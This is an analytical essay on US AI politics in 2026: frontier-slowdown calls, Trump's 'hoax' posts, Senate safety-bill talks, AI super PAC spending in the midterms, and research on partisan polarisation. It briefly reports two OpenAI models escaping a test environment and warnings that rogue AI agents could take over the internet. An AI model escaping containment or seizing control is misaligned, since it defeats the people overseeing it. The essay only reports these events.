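In September 2026 the heads of the four leading American AI companies said that frontier development should slow down. President Trump called the danger a hoax and accused Democrats of spreading it, but several senior Republicans kept working on frontier safety rules.

### A resignation and an essay

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human. Coxon most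 feared systems that make themselves more intelligent, and he thought a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities might be needed to prevent a global race.

Some of his former colleagues publicly agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems.

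Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days. A similar 2024 resignation post by OpenAI's Jan Leike had drawn 6.1 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, attributes the post's reach to its timing. Most Americans had turned against new data centers by then, and two OpenAI models had recently escaped a test environment. In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies had asked the government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development. Lichtenberg also warns that people can come to believe a claim because they keep seeing it, whether or not it is true, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right.

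On September 12, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He warned that rogue AI agents might take over the entire internet, possibly within six months, and proposed measures that included placing outside evaluators in AI companies. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, recorded the responses of Amodei's competitors over the next nine hours. Elon Musk, who had sided with David Sacks against Anthropic eleven months earlier, wrote "Dario is right". Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and said OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the essay's direction was correct but the details needed work.

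### Trump's "hoax" and Johnson's summit

Trump first blamed "a lot of negative forces", without naming them. On September 14 he published six posts on Truth Social. He wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and called the fear of an AI takeover "even wilder" than the investigation of his links to Russia or the "Global Warming Scam", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). He described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers, and accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

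Basu (2026) observed in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump was putting a long and complicated debate into the partisan language he had used for a decade. By listing AI doomerism with the Russia investigation, climate change and his impeachments, Trump gave his supporters a reason unrelated to AI to reject safety warnings.

His remark about presidents was closer to a policy, because he was willing to restrain AI companies when he could set the terms himself. Three months earlier, his administration had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models, and he had asked developers to submit new models for voluntary review.

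House Speaker Mike Johnson took a milder position. He rejected an emergency moratorium and said the companies could slow down without Congress. But he said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", and he wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the major labs to meet as soon as possible, as Basu (2026) reported in *Washington's AI paralysis*.

### Sacks's argument: slow yourselves down

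Sacks, who now chaired the president's council of advisers on science and technology, answered the executives late on September 12. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, quotes much of his post. His case, including what he left implicit, runs as follows:

1. Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, so they largely set the pace that they call dangerous.
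2. No law makes them build more powerful models. The "easiest way not to build superintelligence", Sacks wrote, was for them "to agree not to build it".
3. They ask for something in return: an exemption from antitrust law, which Sacks said would let them "form a cartel", and a government approval process.
4. Both would restrict competition. An approval process would also replace product liability, which already gives companies a reason to be careful.
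5. A company that sincerely feared the pace would slow down first, whether or not it got these things.
6. If they do not slow down, the public will know that their warnings were "just another bid for regulatory capture — or an election-season psyop".

He also said a slowdown would let China catch up. In later interviews he called the reaction to the warnings a "panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*) and suggested somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

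Trump's account contradicts Sacks's. Trump asked why AI companies wanted regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy", while Sacks thought they wanted it because it would protect them. A rule could ruin some companies and enrich others, but no company can expect the same rule to do both to it.

Sacks's preference for product liability also fits poorly with his earlier complaint that states were pursuing the tool instead of the person who misused it, since a product liability claim is made against the maker of the tool. Product liability works well for harm that a company can afford to pay for, but no developer could compensate the victims of the disasters Amodei was describing.

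### Does a refusal to slow down alone prove bad faith?

The main reply to Sacks is that this is a collective action problem, in which each participant does what is best for itself and all of them end up worse off. Suppose two equally advanced companies both believe that racing is dangerous. The numbers in this invented example rank the outcomes for each company, with higher numbers better:

| | B slows down | B races |
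|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. So A races whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each gets 1, although each would have gotten 3 if both had slowed down. A company in this position can sincerely ask for a rule that binds both and still refuse to slow down first.

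A company's refusal to slow down alone is therefore weak evidence about its motives. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or cynical, and that a cynical company would always refuse while a sincere one would refuse nine times out of ten. A refusal should then raise the observer's estimate that the company is cynical from 50 percent to only about 53 percent.

The reply is more convincing if the race is close. A company two years ahead of everyone else could slow down for a year and keep its lead, and Sacks would be right to ask why it had not. In September 2026 the race looked close. OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra and said it had overtaken Anthropic in several fields, while Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought Anthropic was winning. Neither company could safely assume that it could slow down for a year without falling behind.

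Sacks has a better point about the period after September 12. Once all four companies had endorsed a slower pace, each had less reason to fear that the others would exploit its restraint. But they lacked a way to check on one another. Amodei's embedded evaluators might provide one, but Sacks questioned the independence of METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

His word "agree" is also a problem because companies that decide together risk breaking antitrust law, and Sacks opposed exempting them from it. But the collective action problem remains if each company decides alone.

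The same reasoning limits what a national rule could do. Amodei conceded that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because Chinese projects would otherwise overtake them. Sacks and Amodei thus agreed that restraint by one country has little value if a rival country ignores it, but only Amodei applied this reasoning to companies as well.

Karpf shared Sacks's distrust of the companies but drew the opposite conclusion. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but argued that an industry with so much money at stake should not regulate itself. Doubts about Amodei's motives are a reason to keep him from writing the rules, but they can support a strict law as easily as no law.

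### Where party lines did not hold

Not all Republican politicians followed Trump. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's essay had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Abdul El-Sayed, a left-wing candidate for the same seat, had called for a pause three days earlier.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was investigating what he called AI's "existential risk". His year-old bill with Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the Energy Department test advanced models before release and would fine developers at least $1 million a day if they refused. The bill is much stricter than California's SB 53.

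Ted Cruz, who had dismissed such dangers as "all theoretical" in 2024, had changed his position the most. Within about two days of Coxon's post, he called the risk "scary as hell". As chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, he was negotiating a safety bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

That bill grew out of a plan by Klobuchar and John Thune, the Republican majority leader, to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them. By September 11 the negotiators were considering a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products to prevent such risks. The government could also block the release of certain models, with a role for federal courts (Rozen (2026), *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps (Reuters (2026), *US Senators Mull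 Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). These ideas are closer to California's vetoed SB 1047 than to SB 53.

The draft would also override state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. On September 16, a coalition objected to any deal that traded state laws for federal rules. Its letter, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), asked senators to set binding federal standards, require independent audits, and let states go further. The signatories, who included the progressive consumer group Public Citizen and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, a research organization, did not mention discrimination in the letter.

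Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but not on what to do about it:

| Politician | Party | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar | Independent; Democrat | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, with up to 20 years in prison for violators |
| Ro Khanna | Democrat | A federal agency that certifies models before release, mandatory insurance and a safety agreement with China |
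| Chris Van Hollen | Democrat | Federal safety reviews of OpenAI's models |
| Ruben Gallego | Democrat | A bipartisan Senate committee on AI with subpoena power |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Republican; Republican; Democrat | Negotiations on duties to test for and prevent catastrophic risks |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Republican; Democrat | Federal evaluation before release |
| Mike Johnson | Republican | A summit first and no moratorium |

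Sanders and Casar think nobody should build advanced AI. Khanna would permit it under license, and Gallego wanted Congress to investigate before choosing a policy. These positions differ too widely for the party to have one settled line on "AI regulation".

The Senate talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz said that the two parties had not agreed on the text and that the committee could not take it up before the lame duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he added, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). None of the proposals had become law by early December, and any that reached Trump would have to survive his veto.

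### What conservative commentators attacked

Commentators who distrusted the warnings could say that AI companies wanted to profit from fear, or that the warnings served the left. The first accusation fits a company of any politics, so only the second would link "doomerism" to "woke AI".

In the days after Coxon resigned, a commentator for The Daily Wire argued that Anthropic had both commercial and ideological motives. The commentator said Anthropic was falling behind OpenAI, so it had reason to cause a panic that would make its product look powerful and lead to rules that could eliminate its competitors. The commentator also claimed that such companies dream of banning "all other non-woke, open-source AI models", complained of Claude's "woke nonsense", compared the warnings to "climate alarmism", and said Democrats wanted to decide which models survive so that they could control what people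 read.

This comes closer to merging the labels than anything Trump or Sacks said that month. But "woke" here describes a chatbot's opinions, not a fairness rule, and the commentator never mentions hiring software, audits or Colorado's law.

The evidence for a plot is weak. Several advocacy groups that promoted Coxon's post within minutes had received money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. This funding suggests a network of like-minded people, but not that Anthropic arranged for a departing employee to accuse it of gambling with human lives just before it sold shares. Coxon told Fox News that he had not coordinated his resignation with anyone.

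The commentator also wrote that "pretty much the entire Democratic Party" had lined up behind Coxon, citing 22 politicians who answered the post with calls to regulate AI. Three of them were Republicans: Cruz and Representatives Anna Paulina Luna and Nathaniel Moran. The other 19 included two governors, which leaves 17 of the roughly 260 Democrats in Congress.

Yet in the same piece, the commentator says it is unwise to leave AI companies without "controls or regulations of any kind", calls misaligned AI the core risk, and asks for "serious people we can trust (so not Democrats)" to put controls in place. This is a clear example of partisan coding, since the commentator accepts much of the case for a rule but would reject the rule if it came from the other party.

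Charles Wilcox also accused Anthropic of self-interest in The Blaze on November 24, a week after the company first sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026) accused it of campaigning for years to amplify fear and rig the industry's rules, partly by casting suspicion on open-weight competitors. The Blaze tagged the column "doomers", "leftism" and "effective altruism", a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much AI safety work. Tags are weaker evidence than an argument, because editors often choose them to attract readers. Still, these tags present safety warnings as left-wing to anyone browsing the site, while Wilcox's opening argument would apply equally to a company run by Republicans.

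Townhall, another conservative site, presented Sacks's challenge only as a matter of AI companies' self-interest. Its headline was *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), and the site's keywords include "regulatory capture" but nothing about wokeness, the left or effective altruism. The American Conservative, which had endorsed the Justice Department's case against Colorado's fairness rule, announced Amodei's essay under the neutral headline *Top AI Leaders Call for AI Slowdown* (Day, 2026).

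Conservative outlets thus shared a suspicion of Anthropic's motives more than a theory about its politics.

### Too cautious or too careless

Distrust of the companies also led to two legal disputes with opposite complaints. On September 18, four chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would harm paying customers (AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026)).

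The plaintiffs relied on the executives' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. It does not forbid competitors from independently doing the same thing, and the Supreme Court held in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) that parallel conduct alone is not enough to support a claim. Companies may also jointly ask the government for rules, even rules that would hurt their rivals.

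Musk endorsed an opinion when he said "Dario is right", but that alone is not a promise. Altman's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs because it could mean that OpenAI intended to coordinate without permission. They would still need to prove an agreement and harm from it.

The suit partly supports the companies' case against Sacks, because it shows that the legal risk they wanted a waiver for was real. The Trump administration was no more willing than Sacks to grant one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

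The FTC suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI were not cautious enough. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed both companies over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

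The commission was using the same consumer protection power it had invoked in July against Colorado's fairness law. A company that advertises a safe model and hides the model's failures may be deceiving customers, so the inquiry does not depend on any theory about extinction. Still, a federal agency was investigating AI safety failures a month after the president called fear of AI a hoax. The inquiry could produce useful evidence, but it could also become another way to pressure a company the administration disliked.

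### Partisan coding without "woke AI"

The September dispute made frontier safety more partisan without tying it closely to fairness rules. Trump blamed Democrats, and Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials, but neither used the word "woke". In October 2025 Sacks had described safety laws as a way to bring in "woke AI", but his new argument about voluntary restraint would apply to any company, whatever its values. Of the speakers in this dispute, only the Daily Wire commentator clearly joined the two labels.

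The main legal text is some evidence that the two labels have not merged, although it could affect both kinds of rule. The Senate negotiators wanted to create a federal frontier safety rule in exchange for overriding state AI laws. If the override also covered fairness rules, states would lose both kinds of rule, but the federal law would replace only the frontier safety rules. Republicans such as Cruz and Thune could support that bargain only if they regarded the two kinds of rule as different.

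Neither kind of rule advanced in Congress that autumn, so there is little to learn from comparing their fates. The majority leader and a committee chairman were at least working on a frontier safety bill. The best hint about public opinion is Rogers's statement asking for a slowdown. Rogers, a Trump ally in a competitive state, evidently did not expect the request to lose Republican votes, even though the president was about to call the fears behind it a hoax.

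## AI money in the 2026 elections

Mike Rogers, the Michigan Republican who had called for a slowdown, lost his Senate race in November 2026 to Abdul El-Sayed. Both men wanted to slow AI down, so the result can't show whether that position loses a Republican votes. The ads in the wider campaign are more informative, because they show which attacks professionals expected to work. Campaigns usually test a message on voters before paying to broadcast it, as Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) points out.

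### Two networks with an arm for each party

Most of the AI money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. The best-funded network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million.

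An NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) put the network's total at more than $75 million in June, while Guardrails Alliance (2026), which campaigns against the network, puts it at $125.5 million. Leading the Future supports Democrats through a committee named Think Big and Republicans through another named American Mission. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Leading the Future gave each committee $10 million in the second quarter of 2026. An allied group, Alliance for a Better Future, backed Republicans.

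Public First began a few months later to oppose Leading the Future and argue for stronger safeguards. Its Democratic arm is Jobs and Democracy, and its Republican arm is Defending Our Values. Gage counts $40 million from Anthropic to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the network. Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending that money on elections, but Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). In July the nonprofit announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

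Both networks therefore wanted allies in both parties and had reason to avoid making AI policy a partisan cause. Two populist groups on the left, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, had a different aim, which Gage describes as making AI-industry money toxic and making Democrats the party that stands up to it. Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy launched Tomorrow Together in September 2026. Guardrails Alliance gets its money from AI-industry employees and from unions of teachers and professors.

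By Gage's count, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by November 6. Safety advocates and populists, who wanted stricter rules, accounted for $44.4 million, and the technology right, which wanted lighter ones, accounted for $27.9 million. Leading the Future, which was on the side of lighter rules, still had more than $20 million in the bank.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025 Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress in Manhattan. Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI safety law. The committee called his bill ideological and harmful to American competitiveness, according to Particle.news' *AI-Backed Super PAC Targets N.Y. Lawmaker Behind RAISE Act in First Move*. Bores (2026) wrote in The Nation that the committee's founders had pledged at least $10 million and wanted to "make an example"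 of him.

"Ideological" is close to the charge of wokeness, though the RAISE Act is about catastrophes, not discrimination. The committee's first ad to voters, in December, was about the RAISE Act, but its second, six weeks later, attacked Bores over Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations. It accused him of "building and selling the tech for ICE" at the data company Palantir, where he had worked from 2014 to 2019 (*The Campaign to Take Down Alex Bores Is Just the Beginning*, 2026). Think Big had spent nearly $120,000 on the first ad and soon reported $326,000 for the second (City & State, 2026). Bores demanded that it stop making "false and defamatory statements".

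Leading the Future's network attacked Bores for working at Palantir, a company that one of its own backers, Joe Lonsdale, had cofounded. By June, a Think Big ad was claiming that corporate interests had "bought and sold" Bores. Fortune (2026) reported that his supporters ran an ad in which a robotic voice introduced itself as the AI super PAC "funded by Trump's megadonors". Rival Democrats argued in a debate that his AI proposals would favor technology firms, which is roughly the charge of regulatory capture, but from the left.

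*Consider supporting Alex Bores*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, argued that the committee avoided AI safety because its own position was "wildly unpopular". That may be true, but a consultant with no view on AI would probably also have chosen ICE to attack him on in a liberal district, where the word "woke" would be unlikely to hurt a candidate among Manhattan Democrats. The Bores ads show that the committee did not trust its case against the law to win this primary. They are weak evidence of how Republican voters would have responded to either label.

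Safety groups spent $19 million to support Bores, and Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him (Rogelberg, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). He lost on June 23 to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won 39 percent of the vote with $10 million in help from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Lasher had cosponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centers, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). He told the two AI companies that he would not be taking his cues "from either of you".

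Leading the Future had defeated Bores, the law's sponsor, but the nomination went to one of the law's cosponsors. The committee may even have helped Bores, who was polling in single digits before it made him well known.

### Advertisements without the labels

Republican primaries are a better test of whether the labels win votes. In Texas, American Mission accounted for more than three-quarters of AI-related spending on congressional races through mid-March, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. The candidates Leading the Future supported there included Chris Gober, a lawyer for Elon Musk. Gober promised on his website to protect American innovation from "China's economic espionage" and to invest in AI infrastructure, according to NOTUS. These promises favored the industry but included neither label.

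Most of the networks' ads did not discuss AI. In the early primaries, ads from both Leading the Future and Public First focused on immigration, Donald Trump and health care, according to Particle.news' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads*. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who supports safety rules, won his primary on the day Bores lost.

Leading the Future had a reason to avoid the labels even where they might have worked, because it needed Democratic votes for a national law. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) reported that the group endorsed three Democrats in May and that its co-leader Josh Vlasto spoke of "putting the politics and extremes aside". Calling AI rules "woke" in Texas would have embarrassed the candidates the group was supporting in other states.

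Alliance for a Better Future had less need for such caution, and it ran the closest thing to an ad against "AI regulation" in general. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the group's ad for Roger Marshall, a Republican senator from Kansas, promoted AI and warned that politicians such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Bernie Sanders would try to regulate it "for their benefit". This is a simple form of partisan coding, because the ad named two politicians Kansans disliked instead of identifying a fault in any rule. Marshall lost, but AI groups spent only $81,000 on his behalf, so his defeat is poor evidence of how well the message works.

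The main accounts of the campaign do not describe any candidate's ad against "woke AI" or "doomers". Tech Oversight, which campaigns for stricter rules on technology companies, searched most broadly. It checked television captions, radio transcripts and online ad libraries from July 1 to October 30 and found ads on "tech accountability" from 125 Democratic and 28 Republican campaigns in 136 federal and governors' races.

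The search terms included "data center", "big tech", "surveillance" and "online safety", so the search could have missed an ad that complained only of "woke AI". It could also have missed ads on streaming television, which the group's monitoring service does not record. A few such ads may have run, but if "woke AI" had been a major Republican theme, reporters would probably have heard about it some other way.

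Democrats mostly blamed data centers for high electricity bills or accused Republicans of doing favors for rich donors. Others promised to protect children online, and a few warned of AI's dangers or of insurers using AI to deny health coverage. The insurance ads concerned automated decisions about people, which fairness rules also cover, but they were about denied care, not discrimination. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called her Republican opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". In Ohio, Sherrod Brown said in his victory speech, "I do not work for data centers" (Hendrix, 2026, *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*).

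### The November results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress, gaining more than 40 House seats and at least seven Senate seats, including the party's first in Kansas since 1932 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The table is based on Gage and White's tallies and leaves out Leading the Future's victories in safe seats.

| Group | Democrats | Republicans |
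|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Supported Jared Moskowitz (Florida's 25th district), who won | Supported Darline Graham (South Carolina Senate), Aaron Flint (Montana's 1st) and Laurie Buckhout (North Carolina's 1st), who all lost |
| Alliance for a Better Future | None | Supported Senate candidates in Iowa, Kansas, Maine and Michigan, who all lost |
| Public First | Supported Manny Rutinel (Colorado's 8th), Brian Poindexter (Ohio's 7th), Bob Brooks (Pennsylvania's 7th) and Scott Wiener (California's 11th), who all won | Supported Carlos De La Cruz (Texas's 35th), Alex Mealer (Texas's 9th), Rhett Marques (Alabama's 2nd) and Scott Singer (Florida's 25th), who lost, and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who won |
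| Tomorrow Together | None | Opposed six, who all lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | Opposed Jimmy Gomez (California's 34th), who lost | Opposed four, who all lost |

Gage gives the two populist groups a record of 11 for 11, counting Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him. Public First's record also needs qualifying, because it supported Marques and Ricketts with spending in their primaries.

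### Why the results do not show what the money did

A candidate's party predicts these outcomes better than the source of the money. In Florida's 25th district, the clearest example, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Public First supported the Republican, and the Democrat won. The Republicans Public First supported lost with few exceptions, as did those the industry supported, which suggests that voters were not rewarding support for AI safety.

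The populist groups' perfect record has a similar explanation. Most of their targets were Republicans, and Raw Story's *Democrats target four Republicans over 'nitroglycerin' issue that 'voters hate'* (2026) described the first four House members on Tomorrow Together's list as vulnerable. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that year, so many of these candidates would have lost anyway. Only Gomez, a Democrat, lost against the national trend, and we cannot tell from one race why voters rejected him.

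Safe seats distort the record in the other direction, by inflating win rates. At the time of a CNBC report, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, and two had not yet faced voters. The crypto industry's results in the same elections show why such a rate can mislead. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) finds that the largest crypto network won all 74 of its races with a clear or likely favorite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its win rate was 91 percent overall but 56 percent in competitive races. Five days before the election, Sledge found that AI committees had also avoided hard races, with only 5 percent of their direct spending going to contested general election races.

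Data centers make the vote even harder to interpret. Voters opposed them in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters considered "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor, but a person who resents an electricity bill and a person who fears a rogue model would give the same answer. The poll result therefore doesn't show what voters think of bias audits or catastrophe reports.

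### A more Democratic group of supporters

The elections can change the politics of frontier rules even if no ad changed anyone's mind. In the general election races in the table, Public First backed four Democrats and five Republicans. All four Democrats won but only one Republican did, so Democrats were 44 percent of the candidates and 80 percent of the winners. Nine candidates are too few to represent Congress, and a candidate who accepts a group's help does not necessarily share all its views. But the Democratic wave also replaced Republicans across the country, including some who might have supported safety rules, with Democrats.

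Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, won the San Francisco seat of Nancy Pelosi, who had opposed SB 1047. In Colorado, Rutinel, who had sponsored the state's fairness law as a legislator, defeated Gabe Evans, one of the two congressmen who had complained to the Commerce Department about that law and New York's frontier law. Public First's network spent $600,000 against Evans, so money from the safety movement helped elect a sponsor of the country's best-known fairness rule. Nothing suggests that the network chose Rutinel because of the law, but conservatives who already believe that safety advocates want to bring in "woke AI" can now cite his election as an example.

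A federal frontier AI law will still need Republican support, because Democrats will not have the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, or the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a Trump veto. Cruz and Hawley remain in the Senate, although Cruz will no longer control the Commerce Committee. At the end of September, Trump favored a voluntary accord in which AI companies promised outside audits and board oversight. If Democrats try to turn such promises into law, the dispute could easily become a partisan one about Trump's authority.

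Populist Democrats also want to make the issue their own. ABC News' *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda* (2026) reported that, ten days after the election, a Democratic political group was already starting a campaign to shape the AI agenda before the 2028 presidential election. If AI safety becomes a Democratic cause, Public First will find it harder to recruit Republican allies. A rule's supporters, as well as its opponents, can make it seem partisan.

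### What the elections add to the four tests

Andreessen attacked both the AI fairness and AI safety camps in 2023, but the committee he helped fund supported candidates in both parties and used neither label in its messages to voters. It did tell the press that the RAISE Act was "ideological", which is the best evidence in its own statements that the two labels have merged.

The campaign produced no legal text. The national law that Leading the Future wants could displace both AI fairness rules and frontier safety rules, as the 2025 moratorium would have.

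People who had written fairness rules and people who had written frontier safety rules both won seats in Congress, but the money was less evenly divided. Gage found no political spending by AI ethics advocates, the natural supporters of fairness rules, so the rival networks were fighting over frontier rules and preemption. Fairness rules had no comparable defender, and their opponents did not need to run ads against them.

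In their ads, Democratic campaigns are more than four times as likely as Republican ones to attack technology companies or promise to hold them accountable. This partisan divide formed around electricity bills, donors and data centers, and a voter could take either side without having heard of AI fairness or frontier safety rules.

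## What voters and state legislators think

Campaign ads show which messages consultants trusted, but surveys can measure opinion on each kind of rule directly. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, reports the earliest useful survey, which was emailed to all 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, a year before ChatGPT made AI famous. Only 129 offices, in 44 states, replied. Republicans held 54 percent of legislative seats but made up 65 percent of the sample.

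The researchers also studied AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022 to learn why some bills on a new subject divide legislators by party while others do not.

### Four partisan triggers

Jacobson and colleagues propose four "partisan triggers": how sponsors define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who lobbies and testifies, and which established policy field the bill falls into.

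The parties agreed on the problem in general. Sixty-five percent of the legislators surveyed wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose between two statements, 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans said AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than something developers could easily address.

Legislators found it harder to agree once a debate turned to race. In 2019 Representative Chaney, an Idaho Republican, sponsored a bill that originally required proof that software used to estimate the risk of releasing defendants before trial was free of bias. Opponents in committee disputed that such bias existed, and Chaney argued instead for transparency, saying "at a minimum we need to see inside the black box". Legislators removed the bias requirement, kept the public's right to inspect the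 software's documents, and passed the bill unanimously.

The parties in the survey differed more clearly over how to govern AI. Among Democrats, 67 percent favored formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans, while 53 percent of Republicans preferred government monitoring and incentives. But 45 percent of all legislators would support requiring companies to assess the risks of certain AI products, and the parties again did not differ significantly. Both Colorado's fairness law and the frontier laws later relied on such assessments.

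In 2019, Illinois passed a law with support from both parties that required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. A 2021 amendment required employers that let AI alone decide who gets an in-person interview to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. One Republican defended this as "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of Republicans voted against it. The amendment addressed a different problem from the original law and used a different policy tool, so we can't tell from this case which change lost those votes.

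Two Colorado laws allow a better comparison. A 2021 law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote, even though it only required insurers to test their own systems and report the results, without enforcement. A much stricter 2022 law paused purchases of facial recognition by police and public schools. Republicans split on it, and some vocal opponents of the insurance bill voted for it. Since the weaker law divided the parties more, strictness was probably not the main cause of the division.

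The two bills drew very different witnesses. Ten insurance associations opposed the 2021 bill or asked for major changes, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and no academics testified. Six academics supported the 2022 bill, and only two witnesses opposed it. This fits the survey, in which Republicans gave much more weight to the views of private companies than Democrats did, while the two parties gave academics the same weight on ethical questions.

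An industry can also lead Republicans to support regulation. In Idaho, a trade group for bail insurers helped draft Chaney's bill, because software that helps defendants go free without bail threatens its members' business.

The last trigger is the policy field. Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to say that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits in policing (51 to 18 percent) and autonomous weapons (65 to 29 percent), where the parties already disagreed. They barely differed on self-driving cars (28 to 31 percent). A bill's sponsors can sometimes choose its field, which Jacobson and colleagues call "subsystem shopping". The facial recognition bill covered schools as well as police, which kept the debate from being only about crime.

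### Why two AI bills can divide legislators differently

The same four triggers can be applied to the best-known fairness law and the best-known frontier law:

| Trigger | Colorado's SB 24-205 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Discrimination, a long-standing party dispute | Catastrophes, on which neither party had a settled position |
| Tool | Duty of care, with assessments and notices | Publication and reporting |
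| Affected companies | Thousands of employers, lenders, landlords and others | A few developers, one of which supported the bill |
| Policy field | Civil rights and consumer protection | Technology and public safety |

Colorado's SB 24-205 did not consistently divide the parties more than SB 53 did, though on this reading it should have. Half of Colorado's Republican senators voted for it, while SB 53 had only Democratic sponsors. The triggers therefore explain party fights better than they predict them. They also tend to change together, so an analyst who knows how a vote came out can usually find a trigger to fit it.

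The case studies also omit any bills that failed because of party conflict, since they cover only bills that became law. None of those laws concerned catastrophic risk.

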